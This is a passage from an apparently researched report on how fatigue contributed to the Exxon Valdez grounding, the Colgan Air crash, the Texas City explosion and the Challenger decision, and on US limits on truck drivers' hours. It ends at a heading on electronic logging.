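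| Account | Night | Afternoon | Condition at the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Shipping | asleep 1:00 to 7:20 a.m. | asleep 1:30 to 5:00 p.m. | nearly 10 hours' sleep in 24 |
| Roberts and Moore | asleep until 7:20 a.m. | nap 1:00 to 1:50 p.m. | awake about 10 hours since the nap |
| NTSB | as little as 4 hours' sleep | nap of 1 to 2 hours | as little as 5 or 6 hours' sleep in 24 |
| Testimony cited by the Alaska Oil Spill Commission | up by about 6 a.m. | no sleep | awake up to 18 hours |

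The company's account is the hardest to believe, because witnesses said Cousins was on deck in the early afternoon and at dinner from 4:30. The other three accounts still differ widely. Eighteen hours awake is slightly more than the 17 hours that Dawson and Reid compared with 0.05 percent blood alcohol, but a man who had slept until 7:20 and then napped would have been in much better condition.

Whichever account of Cousins's sleep is right, he appears to have had less time off duty than US law required. An officer who took charge of the navigation watch on leaving port needed six hours off duty in the previous 12. The ship cast off at 9:12 p.m., so the 12 hours began at 9:12 a.m. If Cousins worked his scheduled watch until 11:50 a.m. and relieved the chief mate at 5 p.m., he had at most 5 hours and 10 minutes off in that period, and less if he did any work during the afternoon. The NTSB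 found no evidence that Exxon Shipping had a programme to make sure its mates complied with the requirement.

### A crew with no rested officer

No rested officer was available to relieve Cousins. The chief mate had worked through the entire loading and was asleep. The second mate was due on watch at midnight but was also asleep and, according to Time's *Exxon Valdez*, exhausted. Cousins knew how long the second mate had worked and had told him to take his time. The NTSB wrote in its accident report that "there were no rested deck officers on the Exxon Valdez" available when the ship left the terminal.

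The ship had a crew of 20, including the captain. The Coast Guard allowed crews as small as 15 on Exxon's tankers, and the company planned to reduce crews to 16 on its most automated ships. According to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission, tankers in the 1950s had crews of 40 to 42 and carried about an eighth as much oil.

Automation justified much of this reduction, but it saved work mainly in the engine room and at sea. The NTSB found that the Coast Guard had given almost no thought to the workload in port, where tanker crews do their most demanding work just before they sail. It noted that the Coast Guard normally based structural standards on a ship in adverse loading conditions, sometimes the worst possible. It asked for the same rigour in setting crew sizes, which in effect meant requiring spare crew capacity. It also told shipping companies to drop personnel policies, including appraisal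 criteria, that encouraged people to work long hours regardless of fatigue.

### The missed turn

After the harbour pilot left the ship at 11:24 p.m., the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, steered out of the outbound shipping lane to avoid floating ice, on a course that would reach Bligh Reef unless the ship turned back in time. He had the helmsman engage the autopilot but did not tell Cousins. At about 11:53 he went to his cabin, leaving Cousins to make the turn near Busby Island, three miles north of the reef, although company policy required two officers on the bridge.

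According to the ship's log, Cousins started the turn at 11:55. Roberts and Moore describe a six-minute delay before he and the helmsman reacted to the ship not turning as ordered. At 12 knots, it travelled more than a nautical mile in that time. The lookout reported the Bligh Reef light on the wrong side of the ship, and Cousins ordered more and more rudder, but it was too late to prevent the grounding.

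A six-minute failure to notice that an order has had no effect is consistent with sleep loss, which harms sustained attention more than most other abilities. But Cousins was also alone, and had to plot the ship's position, look out for ice and supervise a helmsman who had been criticised in appraisals for his ship handling. Cousins had about a year's experience as a deck officer. A simulation suggested that the helmsman may have set the rudder to 10 degrees as ordered and soon afterwards let it slip to 4 or 5. Roberts and Moore thought a third mate might well miss such an error for six minutes, and they did not say he would have to be tired.

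The NTSB did not separate these influences. Its probable cause, adopted in July 1990, lists five failures:

- The third mate did not manoeuvre the ship properly, because of fatigue and excessive workload.
- The captain did not provide a proper navigation watch, because alcohol had impaired him.
- Exxon Shipping did not provide a fit captain or a rested and sufficient crew.
- The Coast Guard's vessel traffic service, which was supposed to track ships by radar, was ineffective because of poor equipment, too few staff, inadequate training and weak management oversight.
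- Pilotage was ineffective. Pilots with local knowledge left outbound ships before they had passed the reef.

The traffic service could probably have prevented the grounding however tired Cousins was. The ship held its course toward the reef for nearly 18 minutes, and the NTSB thought a radio call asking about the crew's intentions would probably have led him to turn earlier or use more rudder.

The captain's drinking is also in dispute, even though alcohol leaves a chemical trace, because he was not tested until about ten hours after the grounding. The test found a blood alcohol level of 0.06 percent, above the Coast Guard's limit of 0.04. Time reported in 1989 that some toxicologists had calculated a level of 0.22 percent at the time of the grounding, but thought it more plausible that Hazelwood had been drinking afterwards. His crewmates said he had not been drunk. The NTSB concluded that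 he was impaired, based on the test, recordings of his speech and a series of questionable decisions.

The evidence is therefore strong that the crew as a whole was fatigued, and moderate that fatigue caused the missed turn. Exxon Shipping sent the ship to sea without a rested deck officer. Cousins was probably short of sleep, but a rested third mate with the same workload and helmsman might also have turned late. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission was more cautious than the NTSB. A study it commissioned called it "conceivable" that excessive hours had contributed, and the commission put more weight on the gradual decline of oversight over 12 years.

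### Two pilots in the crew room

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person in the house. The flight had left from Newark, where both pilots were based, though both lived far away.

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Home | near Tampa, Florida | near Seattle, Washington |
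| Journey to Newark | evening flight on 9 February, then a two-day trip | overnight on two cargo flights, arriving 6:23 a.m. on 12 February |
| Last main sleep | apparently in the Newark crew room, with chances to sleep of about 5 and 4 hours | about 3.5 hours on the flights, then about 5.5 hours in the crew room |
| Awake at the crash | at least 15 hours, if he woke at about 7 a.m. | about 9 hours |
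| Time of the crash | his usual bedtime | about 3 hours before her usual bedtime |

The crew room had couches and recliners, but also lights, noise and people coming and going. Colgan prohibited sleeping there overnight but did not enforce the ban. The captain had also spent the night of 9 February there before reporting at 5:30 a.m. Hersman estimated that the captain had a sleep debt of 6 to 12 hours by the time of the crash.

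Even the basic figures are uncertain. A colleague saw the captain asleep sometime that morning, so he may have gone back to sleep after his 7:26 login. His first recorded phone call was at 10:12, so he could have been awake for only about 12 hours. The first officer texted that she had napped for six hours, but Hersman doubted this because a flight attendant recalled talking to her after 11 a.m.

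The NTSB found that both pilots' schedules were legal and not excessive. Each had flown 16 hours in the previous seven days, and the captain had more than 21 hours off before he was due to report. Their fatigue came from where and when they slept, which limits on flight and duty time don't control.

### The response to the stall warning

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. On the Colgan aircraft, a device called a stick shaker warned of an approaching stall by vibrating the control column.

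According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the captain had set a switch for icing conditions, which made the stall warning, called the stick shaker, come on at a higher speed. But the first officer requested landing speeds without mentioning ice, so the crew was aiming for 118 knots instead of 138. A red and black marker on the speed display began to rise as the aircraft slowed, and neither pilot reacted to it for 18 seconds. The stick shaker then went off at 131 knots, when the aircraft was still 20 to 22 knots from stalling.

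The captain pulled the control column back with 37 pounds of force, which raised the nose and stalled the wing. A second device, the stick pusher, pushed the column forward three times to recover from the stall. Each time he pulled against it, with 41, 90 and then 160 pounds of force. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which reduced lift further. The cockpit recording ended 27 seconds after the first warning.

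The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Colgan crash was the captain's response to the stick shaker. It listed four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor their speed, their breach of the rule against idle conversation below 10,000 feet, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in ice. It did not list fatigue as a contributing factor, but found separately that the pilots' performance "was likely impaired because of fatigue". It could not conclusively determine the extent of the impairment or how much it contributed to the crash.

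### Why the board left fatigue out

The NTSB staff presentation *Fatigue and Commuting* gives two reasons to doubt that fatigue caused the Colgan Air crash. The pilots' performance was not consistently poor during the flight, and their errors could have had other causes. Both pilots were talkative and engaged, and the recorder picked up only one yawn from each in two hours. The first officer noticed that an earlier crew had missed a check, and the captain interrupted a conversation to point out another aircraft.

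Other factors could also help explain the Colgan crash. The captain had failed several flight tests at the first attempt over his career and had a history of trouble with basic aircraft control. Another Colgan crew missed the same kind of speed warning a month later, which suggests a weakness in procedures or training. But the comparison doesn't extend to how the captain responded, because the other captain pushed the column forward, applied full power and recovered at once.

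Colleagues described both pilots as competent, so the errors were out of character, and the NTSB accepted that this could point to fatigue. Hersman proposed adding fatigue as a fifth contributing factor, but the board rejected her amendment two to one. She still voted for the report and explained her disagreement in a concurring statement. Vice Chairman Christopher Hart, who voted against the amendment, also filed a statement, but it covers pilot training and flight-data programmes and does not mention fatigue.

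Hersman mainly argued that the board was inconsistent. It had counted the idle conversation as a contributing factor, although the pilots had stopped chatting about two minutes before the speed marker appeared and nobody could measure how much the conversation had mattered. It had also named fatigue in earlier accidents on similar evidence. After a truck and a train collided at Bourbonnais, Illinois, in 1999, investigators could not determine how far fatigue explained the truck driver's actions. The board still included his judgement, which it called "likely impaired by fatigue", in the probable cause.

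The 2004 crash of a commuter aircraft at Kirksville, Missouri, is an even closer parallel. The pilots chatted throughout the flight, breaking the same conversation rule, and the board found that fatigue had likely contributed to their poor performance. The board then asked the FAA to rewrite pilots' hours-of-service rules to account for the length of the duty day, its start time and the workload.

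The evidence was more complete after a crash at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, in 1993, the first aviation accident in which the NTSB named fatigue as a probable cause. Mark Rosekind, a sleep scientist who joined the board after the crash, said in a 2011 talk, *Fatigue in the Workplace and on the Road*, that the crew had recent sleep loss, a sleep debt and disrupted body clocks. He said they made poor decisions, communicated poorly and fixated on one thing.

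Hersman's criticism of the board's consistency is convincing, but it does not settle whether the board was too strict about Colgan or too lenient about Bourbonnais. Her standard was that fatigue should count whenever it is present and the errors are consistent with it. Most human errors are consistent with fatigue, so this would include nearly every accident involving a tired person. The majority's standard would exclude too many, because fatigue makes ordinary errors more likely without changing what they look like. There will almost always be another explanation, particularly for someone with a poor training record.

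Fatigue explains the missed speed marker in the Colgan crash better than it explains the fatal pull on the controls. Overlooking a slow change on a display for 18 seconds is a failure of attention, while pulling against the stick pusher three times, with increasing force, looks more like the "startle and confusion" the NTSB described. Whitney's experiment on feedback suggests that fatigue may have contributed to the pull too, but his subjects had been awake for far longer than either pilot. Fatigue probably made the crash more likely, though the evidence is not enough to estimate by how much.

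### Pilot commuting

Ninety-three of Colgan's 137 Newark pilots called themselves commuters. According to Hersman, about a fifth of the Newark pilots travelled more than 1,000 miles to work. Airlines often open and close bases, so pilots who always lived near their base would have to move house frequently. The first officer had earned $15,800 in the previous year. Neither she nor the captain had a "crash pad", the shared lodging that many commuting pilots rent near their base.

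She also appeared to be getting a cold, which the NTSB thought had probably not affected her flying directly. But declining a flight was expensive for her. She told the captain that if she called in sick, she would have to pay for her own hotel room.

Colgan's 2006 handbook told pilots not to commute on the day they were due to work. The 2008 edition dropped that advice, and the regional chief pilot at Newark did not know how many of his pilots commuted. The NTSB concluded that the pilots had used their rest time badly and that the company had not dealt with the risks of a base where many pilots commuted. It asked the FAA to require airlines to identify commuting pilots, schedule them with fatigue in mind, and provide or find them places to sleep.

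Congress responded to the crash by ordering new rest rules for pilots and asking the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study pilot commuting. The Academies' committee reported in 2011 that commuting could contribute to fatigue, but that there was too little evidence to say how often it did or to justify regulating it. The distance a pilot commutes is a poor guide to fatigue, because a pilot who flies across the country the day before and sleeps in a hotel may be better rested than one who drives for an hour after a bad night.

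The committee advised pilots to get at least six hours of sleep before reporting and to plan their day so that they would be awake for no more than about 16 hours by the end of duty. The Colgan pilots might have come close to meeting both guidelines. According to the NTSB, the captain had about nine hours available for sleep, and the first officer may have slept for about nine. But their sleep was broken and in poor surroundings, which a count of hours does not reflect.

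### How many accidents involve fatigue

The best count of official findings is in Marcus and Rosekind's *Fatigue in transportation* (2017), which reviewed 182 major NTSB investigations. The board had identified fatigue in 20 percent of them, or about 36. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2016), the investigations took place from 2001 to 2012, and the share ranged from 40 percent for highway accidents to 4 percent for marine ones.

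Marcus and Rosekind counted an investigation if fatigue appeared as a probable cause, a contributing factor or merely a finding, so their figure is not the share of accidents that fatigue causes, although it is often repeated as that. Colgan meets their definition, even though the NTSB declined to say that fatigue had contributed to the crash. A count of probable causes alone could be much lower. The NTSB also does not choose its major investigations at random, so the figure cannot be applied to ordinary road crashes or minor incidents.

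Other features of the count could make it too low. In 1999 the NTSB acknowledged that accidents due to fatigue were probably undercounted, because investigators usually have only circumstantial evidence. This may partly explain the tenfold gap between highway and marine accidents. When a lone driver leaves the road without braking, investigators have an obvious reason to suspect sleep. On a ship, several people share the work and an error can take many minutes to cause harm, so there are more possible explanations. The 4 percent figure is therefore not good evidence that ships' crews are well rested.

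### Disasters that happened at night

Articles on sleep often list industrial disasters that began at night. In a 1988 consensus report on sleep and catastrophes, Merrill Mitler and colleagues pointed to the early-morning timing of the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Similar lists include the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, and the Exxon Valdez grounding.

The timing of these accidents fits a fatigue explanation less well than the lists suggest. Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m., within the circadian low that starts at roughly 2 a.m. The Exxon Valdez grounded just after midnight, the Bhopal leak began around midnight or soon after, and Chernobyl's reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m., all before the low. These earlier times do not rule out fatigue, because people are already sleepier than usual at those hours.

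The larger problem is that people choose the examples because they happened at night. Nuclear and chemical plants run day and night, so about a third of their accidents would happen on an eight-hour night shift even if the hour made no difference. If accidents were spread evenly over the day, the chance that three of them would all fall between midnight and 6 a.m. is one in 64, but that counts against coincidence only if the accidents were picked without regard to the time. The Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 both happened in daylight, and investigators raised fatigue in both cases.

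Night work also differs from day work in ways unrelated to sleep. At Chernobyl, the electricity grid's need for power delayed a test from the day into the night, when a less prepared shift ran it. The hour mattered at least partly because of who was on duty and what they knew.

Even where night work raises the risk, most night-time accidents might have happened anyway. Folkard and Tucker found about 30 percent more injuries on night shifts than on morning shifts. If the whole difference were due to the hour, night work would account for 30 of every 130 night-shift injuries, or 23 percent, and the other 100 would have occurred at the morning rate. The share could be higher for disasters that depend on someone noticing a warning, but we can't tell that from the time of the accident.

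Roberts and Moore begin their study with nearly the same list: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Exxon Valdez. They use it to ask whether organisations can manage dangerous technology. The list does not include how long anyone had slept, so it suits their argument as well as it suits one about sleep.

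## What happens when skilled staff work long hours around a start-up or launch?

Trained specialists worked far beyond their normal hours for weeks before the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Texas City they were restarting a plant, and at NASA they were trying to keep up with a launch schedule. Because such surges are temporary, staff may accept hours they would refuse as a permanent schedule. Most of the extra work falls on the people who already run the system, since few outsiders know it well enough to help.

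### The restart at Texas City

On 21 February 2005, BP shut down part of a unit that made petrol components at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, for maintenance. Four crews normally took turns running the unit, but for the shutdown and restart BP split the operators into two crews, who worked 12-hour shifts seven days a week. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the day-shift board operator, who controlled the unit from a central control room, had worked 29 days in a row by the restart on 23 March. Three colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days in a row.

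The board operator reported sleeping five to six hours a night in this period, and feeling most rested with seven. The investigators estimated that he lost 1.5 hours a night for 29 days, a sleep debt of 43.5 hours, or about six full nights. A footnote in their report equates this with a month and a half of lost sleep, which appears to be a mistake. The estimate relies on his own account, but his schedule makes it believable. Twelve-hour shifts every day add up to 84 hours a week. If travel, meals, housework and family take another 45 hours, 39 are left for sleep, or 5.6 a night. He slept about as little as Van Dongen's six-hour group, for twice as long.

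The night shift's lead operator began the restart at 2:15 a.m. by filling a 170-foot distillation tower with liquid hydrocarbons. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. He filled it until the gauge read 99 percent, although the written procedure called for 50. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09, but nobody noticed that a second had failed. He kept no record of the steps completed, and left the refinery at 5 a.m., about an hour before the day shift's board operator arrived.

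The day shift began adding liquid again at 9:51 a.m. For about three hours nobody sent any to storage, so the tower kept filling while the faulty gauge showed the level slowly falling.

| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Pressure in the tower rose several times, and each time the operators released it without working out why. At 1:14 p.m. liquid overflowed from the top of the tower, and some of it escaped through a vent stack. Vapour from the liquid exploded six minutes later, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

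### Fatigue and the other causes

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board applied the NTSB's two-part test and concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident. The evidence of fatigue is stronger for the operators than for the Colgan pilots or the third mate of the Exxon Valdez, because the operators had worked for a month without a day off, which leaves much less doubt about their sleep.

The link between fatigue and the error is harder to establish. Staff fixated on the pressure and did not notice for three hours that liquid was entering the tower but not leaving, which the investigators thought typical of tired people. But the board operator's gauge showed a believable, gently falling level, and the second alarm, which should have contradicted it, was silent. The control system displayed inflow and outflow on different screens, and BP had not trained operators on the danger of overfilling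 a tower. A rested operator might well have believed the same reading. Fatigue also does not explain why the night shift filled the tower past the limit in the procedure, since operators routinely did so to avoid running it dry and damaging equipment.

The board operator also had too much to do. He was running three units, which BP had assessed as taking 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in routine operation, and the restart added to that work. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for start-ups. Two technicians who knew the unit well were working elsewhere in the refinery that day.

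Some of the most serious failures came from deadline pressure and could have happened even with well-rested supervisors. Supervisors put off repairing the level gauge until after the restart because they thought there was too little time. On 22 March, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms because time was short, then initialled the form to confirm that the tests were complete.

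The long hours and the heavy workload both reflected a lack of spare staff. According to a 1994 study for Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, deep staff cuts would leave crews large enough for normal operations but with "no additional personnel on hand" for emergencies or absences. BP cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly a quarter in 1999, partly by reducing staff. In the four years before the Safety Board's report, operators and maintenance workers averaged 27 percent overtime.

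### The refinery fatigue standard

BP had no policy on fatigue in 2005, and its contract with the United Steelworkers union set minimum weekly hours but no maximum. The Safety Board asked the union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to write a standard together. The union walked out in August 2009 because it thought company representatives dominated the committee. API published the standard, RP 755, in April 2010.

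The first edition, as API summarised it, allowed seven 12-hour shifts in a row during normal operations and 14 during outages, when a plant is shut for maintenance or repairs. The limits for eight-hour shifts were 10 and 19. The 14-shift limit would have ended the board operator's run of shifts about halfway through. But someone who lost 1.5 hours of sleep a night, as he did, would still have a sleep debt of 21 hours after 14 shifts.

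U.S. Chemical Safety Board staff objected in the *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) that API had relaxed the limits for the riskiest periods. US nuclear plants, by comparison, had to give operators three days off in every 15 during an outage. The staff also criticised the standard's wording because most elements used "should", which made them optional even for companies that adopted it. One of the few firm requirements was that workers tell a supervisor when they were too tired to work safely, although API acknowledged in its own technical guide that people judge their fatigue poorly.

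API justified the longer limits by arguing that a company with a good fatigue management programme could safely allow more hours. The guide also argued that workers plan their lives around an outage, so conditions become more like those at a remote site, where people have few other obligations. The Texas City board operator's month doesn't fit this description well, because he commuted for 30 to 45 minutes each way and spent his free time with his wife and children and on chores and errands. The guide acknowledged that the risk of 14 long shifts in a row for daily commuters "has not been studied by peer reviewed science".

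The US National Sleep Foundation called the standard's limits excessive. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, welcomed the standard but warned that regularly working up to those limits would be unacceptable in the UK.

API issued a second edition in 2019. Seba (2019) reported for Reuters that it was meant to tighten the limits, but that each company could still decide whether and how to apply the standard. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records that API had made several optional items mandatory and set stricter approval requirements for the riskiest exceptions. Sixteen years after the explosion, the agency accepted this as an adequate response.

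### Overtime at Kennedy Space Center

Preparing a space shuttle was round-the-clock work, and every postponed launch added to it. Aldrich (2008), who managed the shuttle programme at the time, recalled in *Challenger* that NASA planned to reach 16 flights a year by the end of 1986. The shuttle Columbia launched on its seventh attempt on 12 January 1986, 16 days before Challenger did.

Staff of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, examined 41,105 weekly timecards from two contractors at Kennedy Space Center. Both companies required a director's approval for more than 20 hours of overtime in a week. About 7 percent of the timecards (2,992) showed more overtime than that.

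Managers described overtime of 20 percent as a 48-hour week, but that was an average, and some people worked much longer. One technicians' team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in successive weeks. A lead electrician worked 50 night shifts in a row, most of them about 12 hours long. One of the contractors, Morton Thiokol, required a vice president's approval to work more than 13 days in a row, and the number of long runs there dropped sharply beyond 12 days. The commission's staff thought the rule might explain this. Nobody at Kennedy monitored overtime for safety. A manager at Lockheed, the other contractor, said most overtime was voluntary and workers wanted their share of it.

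On 6 January, during an earlier attempt to launch Columbia, a faulty switch on a valve produced error messages less than five minutes before lift-off. The console operators misread them and pressed "Continue" instead of overriding the automatic sequence and closing the next valve by hand. Other valves then opened too early and drained liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. Nobody noticed until the temperature at the engine inlets fell below its permitted limit, which stopped the countdown 31 seconds before launch.

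The operators were on their third 12-hour night shift in a row and had been on duty for 11 hours. They were about to start the twelfth hour, the riskiest in Folkard and Tucker's review. In its incident report, Lockheed named fatigue as a major factor, along with the design of the display, poor communication, and inadequate training and staffing. Lockheed put the loss at 18,000 pounds of oxygen, while AmericaSpace's *Bad Days Remembering Shuttle Columbia's Brush With Disaster 35 Years On* (2021) gives 4,000. Lockheed wrote that the loss could have significantly affected Columbia's ability to reach its planned orbit.

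### Sleep before the Challenger decision

On the evening of 27 January, managers and engineers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference about the next day's launch. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold weather would affect the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, but managers at Thiokol and NASA decided to go ahead. The next morning a booster joint burned through, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

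The Presidential Commission's staff interviewed participants about the previous five days and found that some key managers had slept very little the night before the teleconference, or had been awake and on duty for a long time after an early start. NASA had called off a launch on the 27th after hours of delay. The staff wrote that irregular hours and too little sleep "may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere" of the discussion. They put this in an appendix, and the commission avoided specific conclusions about how work schedules had affected managers' judgement. It did conclude that assembly and preparation at the launch site were not a factor in the accident.

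Later writers have often been less careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Decisions Between 1-4 A.M* (1988) reported on Mitler's panel of sleep scientists, which had found no cause-and-effect link between drowsiness and disasters. The article added that people had made last-minute decisions on Challenger before sunrise, but the discussion of the O-rings took place in the evening. HuffPost wrote that some managers had slept only two hours before starting work at 1 a.m. "that morning", which seems to place the short night before the launch itself rather than before the teleconference. A scientific review, *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures*, cites a report on the accident for the claim that lack of sleep was an important reason for the managers' error, which goes further than the commission did.

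Sleep loss is also a poor explanation for most of what went wrong. Aldrich recalled that a NASA project manager had waived O-ring problems on earlier flights as repeats of conditions already accepted. In August 1985, Thiokol presented serious findings about the joints to NASA headquarters but still advised that it was safe to fly. One night of poor sleep can't explain a judgement that people had been making for more than a year. It might have made them slower to see that the cold had changed the problem, as Whitney's experiment suggests, but no one has shown that it did.

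### Why surges are risky

In both cases, the event that made the system unfamiliar also lengthened the working day. A restart or a postponed launch requires rarely used procedures and creates extra work for the few people who know them. Amoco analysed 15 years of refinery operations and found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than during normal operation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited industry guidance that put the figure at five times.

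Suppose fatigue raises the risk of an incident by 30 percent. If a normal day carries one unit of risk and a start-up day carries ten, fatigue adds 0.3 units on the normal day and three on the start-up day. This assumes that fatigue multiplies the existing risk. If it instead added the same amount every day, it would matter no more during a start-up than at any other time. Amoco's ratio may already reflect some fatigue, because its crews probably worked long hours during earlier start-ups.

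A surge can also weaken the checks that would catch a tired person's mistake. At Texas City, the supervisor who stopped the alarm tests also signed them off. Before the Challenger launch, managers who had spent the day on a failed countdown had to judge a technical objection that evening, and the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Its staff recommended that managers should not combine launch duty and office work on the same day. They also recognised that this conflicts with an organisation's wish to have its best experts present at these times. The same conflict could arise before the launch of an AI model if its developers also test it and approve its release.

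The 6 January near miss supports this explanation. Tired operators made a serious error and did not notice it, but a temperature limit stopped the launch. At Texas City, the alarm that might have provided a similar safeguard was broken.

### Surges that ended well

These two cases can show how a surge might cause an accident, but not how often that happens. As with tired flight crews, estimating the frequency would require comparing these cases with similar restarts and launches that went smoothly.

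Ground crews at Kennedy Space Center worked some extraordinarily long weeks, yet Columbia flew safely, and the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger did not blame their work for it. Lockheed recorded 117 minor incidents in 1984 and 147 in 1985, and attributed just over half in each year to human error. Matching those incidents to individual timecards could have shown whether people made more mistakes per hour in their longest weeks. The commission's staff reported both sets of records but did not report matching them.

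Studies of offshore oil platforms offer some evidence that people can cope with working many days in a row. According to API guidance carried by GlobalSpec, workers there adapt better to this schedule and sleep adequately when family and social life do not compete for their time off. This evidence concerns sleep, not errors, and it applies less well to people who go home to their families after each shift.

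## Did limits on truck drivers' hours reduce crashes?

Federal rules have limited US truck drivers' hours since 1938, but nobody has shown how many crashes the limits prevent. There is no comparable group of drivers without limits, and the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* (2016) found that minimum rest and maximum duty had changed little in almost 80 years. The main test came in 2017, when the government made the limits much harder to break without changing them.

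Crashes involving combination trucks (a tractor pulling one or more trailers) killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles each year from 2016 to 2021, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024).

### The current limits

The main limits for drivers carrying goods are in CustomsMobile's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, a copy of the federal regulations from February 2026. The sleeper-berth option and the exceptions are in *Scope of rules in this part* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

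| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Driving | at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty |
| Driving window | no driving after the 14th hour since coming on duty, even if the driver rested in between |
| Break | 30 minutes without driving after 8 hours of driving |
| Weekly cap | no driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 days if the company operates every day |
| Restart | 34 consecutive hours off duty set the weekly count back to zero |
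| Sleeper berth | a driver with a bunk in the truck may split the 10 hours off into two periods, one of at least 7 hours in the bunk and the other of at least 2 |

The limits have many exceptions. Drivers who meet unexpected bad weather or traffic may drive for two extra hours. In Alaska, the limit is 15 hours of driving. During planting and harvest, the limits do not apply to drivers who carry farm goods within 150 air miles of the source.

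Even a driver who follows the main limits can be very tired. For example, a driver might wake at 8 a.m. after a day off and report for work at 3 p.m. Loading takes until 5 p.m. The driver then drives for eight hours, takes a half-hour break at 1 a.m., and drives for another three hours, until 4:30 a.m.

When the driver stops at 4:30 a.m., the 14-hour window still has half an hour left. The driver has been awake for 20.5 hours and has spent the last 2.5 hours driving in the circadian low. In the laboratory study of short sleep schedules published in February 2026, people were less vigilant after 21 hours awake, at about the same time of night. The driver must then take 10 hours off, but in the daytime, when the body clock makes sleep shorter.

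The limits also allow drivers to start two and a half hours earlier each day, because 11 hours of driving, a half-hour break and 10 hours off add up to 21.5 hours. Someone who starts at 6 a.m. on Monday can start at 3:30 a.m. on Tuesday, at 1 a.m. on Wednesday and again at 10:30 that night.

### Changes to the rule since 2003

Drivers' start times could shift even faster under the rules of the early 1960s, which allowed an 18-hour cycle of 10 hours' driving and 8 hours off. The 2003 reform raised the minimum rest to 10 hours and the driving limit to 11. It also introduced the 14-hour window, which keeps running during breaks, and the 34-hour restart.

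The restart made longer weeks possible. A driver can work five 14-hour days, reach the 70-hour cap, take 34 hours off and begin again. That cycle takes six days, so the driver averages about 82 hours of work a week. The National Academies calculated that the 2003 rules raised the maximum driving time from 60 to 77 hours in seven days.

Safety groups led by Public Citizen challenged the reform, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2004 because the agency had not considered the effect on drivers' health. The replacement, FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2005), kept the 11-hour driving limit and the restart.

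FMCSA tightened the restart in a 2011 rule that took full effect in July 2013. According to FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, drivers could use the restart only once every 168 hours, or one week, and it had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m. Limiting drivers to one restart a week cut the maximum average workweek from 82 hours to about 70. The agency had also favoured cutting the daily driving limit to 10 hours, but could not definitively show that this would have greater net benefits.

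The two-night requirement mainly affected night drivers. Someone who finished at 7 p.m. on Friday could return at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 34 hours later. Someone who finished at 6 a.m. on Saturday had to wait until 5 a.m. on Monday, 47 hours later. The requirement was closer to ICAO's advice that people need two full nights to recover from a sleep debt. Carriers objected that it would send more trucks onto the road in the Monday morning rush.

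*Sleep, time, and space*, a review of research on pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, describes a field study of 106 truck drivers by Sparrow and colleagues. On a short reaction-time test, drivers averaged 2.0 lapses after a restart that included one night and 1.7 after a restart that included more than one. They slept for almost nine hours a day during both kinds of restart, but more of that sleep was in the daytime when the restart included only one night.

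The result only weakly supports the two-night requirement, because the difference is small and the researchers did not assign drivers to one kind of restart or the other. Drivers who took one-night restarts were more likely to work nights, which could lower their alertness however long they had rested. The researchers included time of day in their analysis, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

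Congress suspended both restrictions in December 2014, about 17 months after they took effect, and ordered a government study of them. In 2017 the Department of Transportation told Congress that the study had not shown a net benefit for safety, fatigue or health. The restrictions never took effect again, and the regulator later removed them from its regulations.

In 2011, FMCSA promised to compare crash risk after restarts with and without two nights, but in April 2026 it was still seeking permission to collect the data. FMCSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Approval of a New Information Collection Request* (2026) acknowledged that no comprehensive data set existed for the project.

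FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) made the most recent changes, which relaxed four parts of the rule. Local drivers could work longer shifts over a wider area without keeping full logs. In bad conditions, drivers could extend their driving window as well as their driving limit. The timing of the compulsory break depended on hours driven instead of hours on duty, and drivers could do other work during it. The minimum length of the main sleeper-berth period fell from eight hours to seven. FMCSA maintained that the changes would not harm safety.

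### The electronic logging mandate

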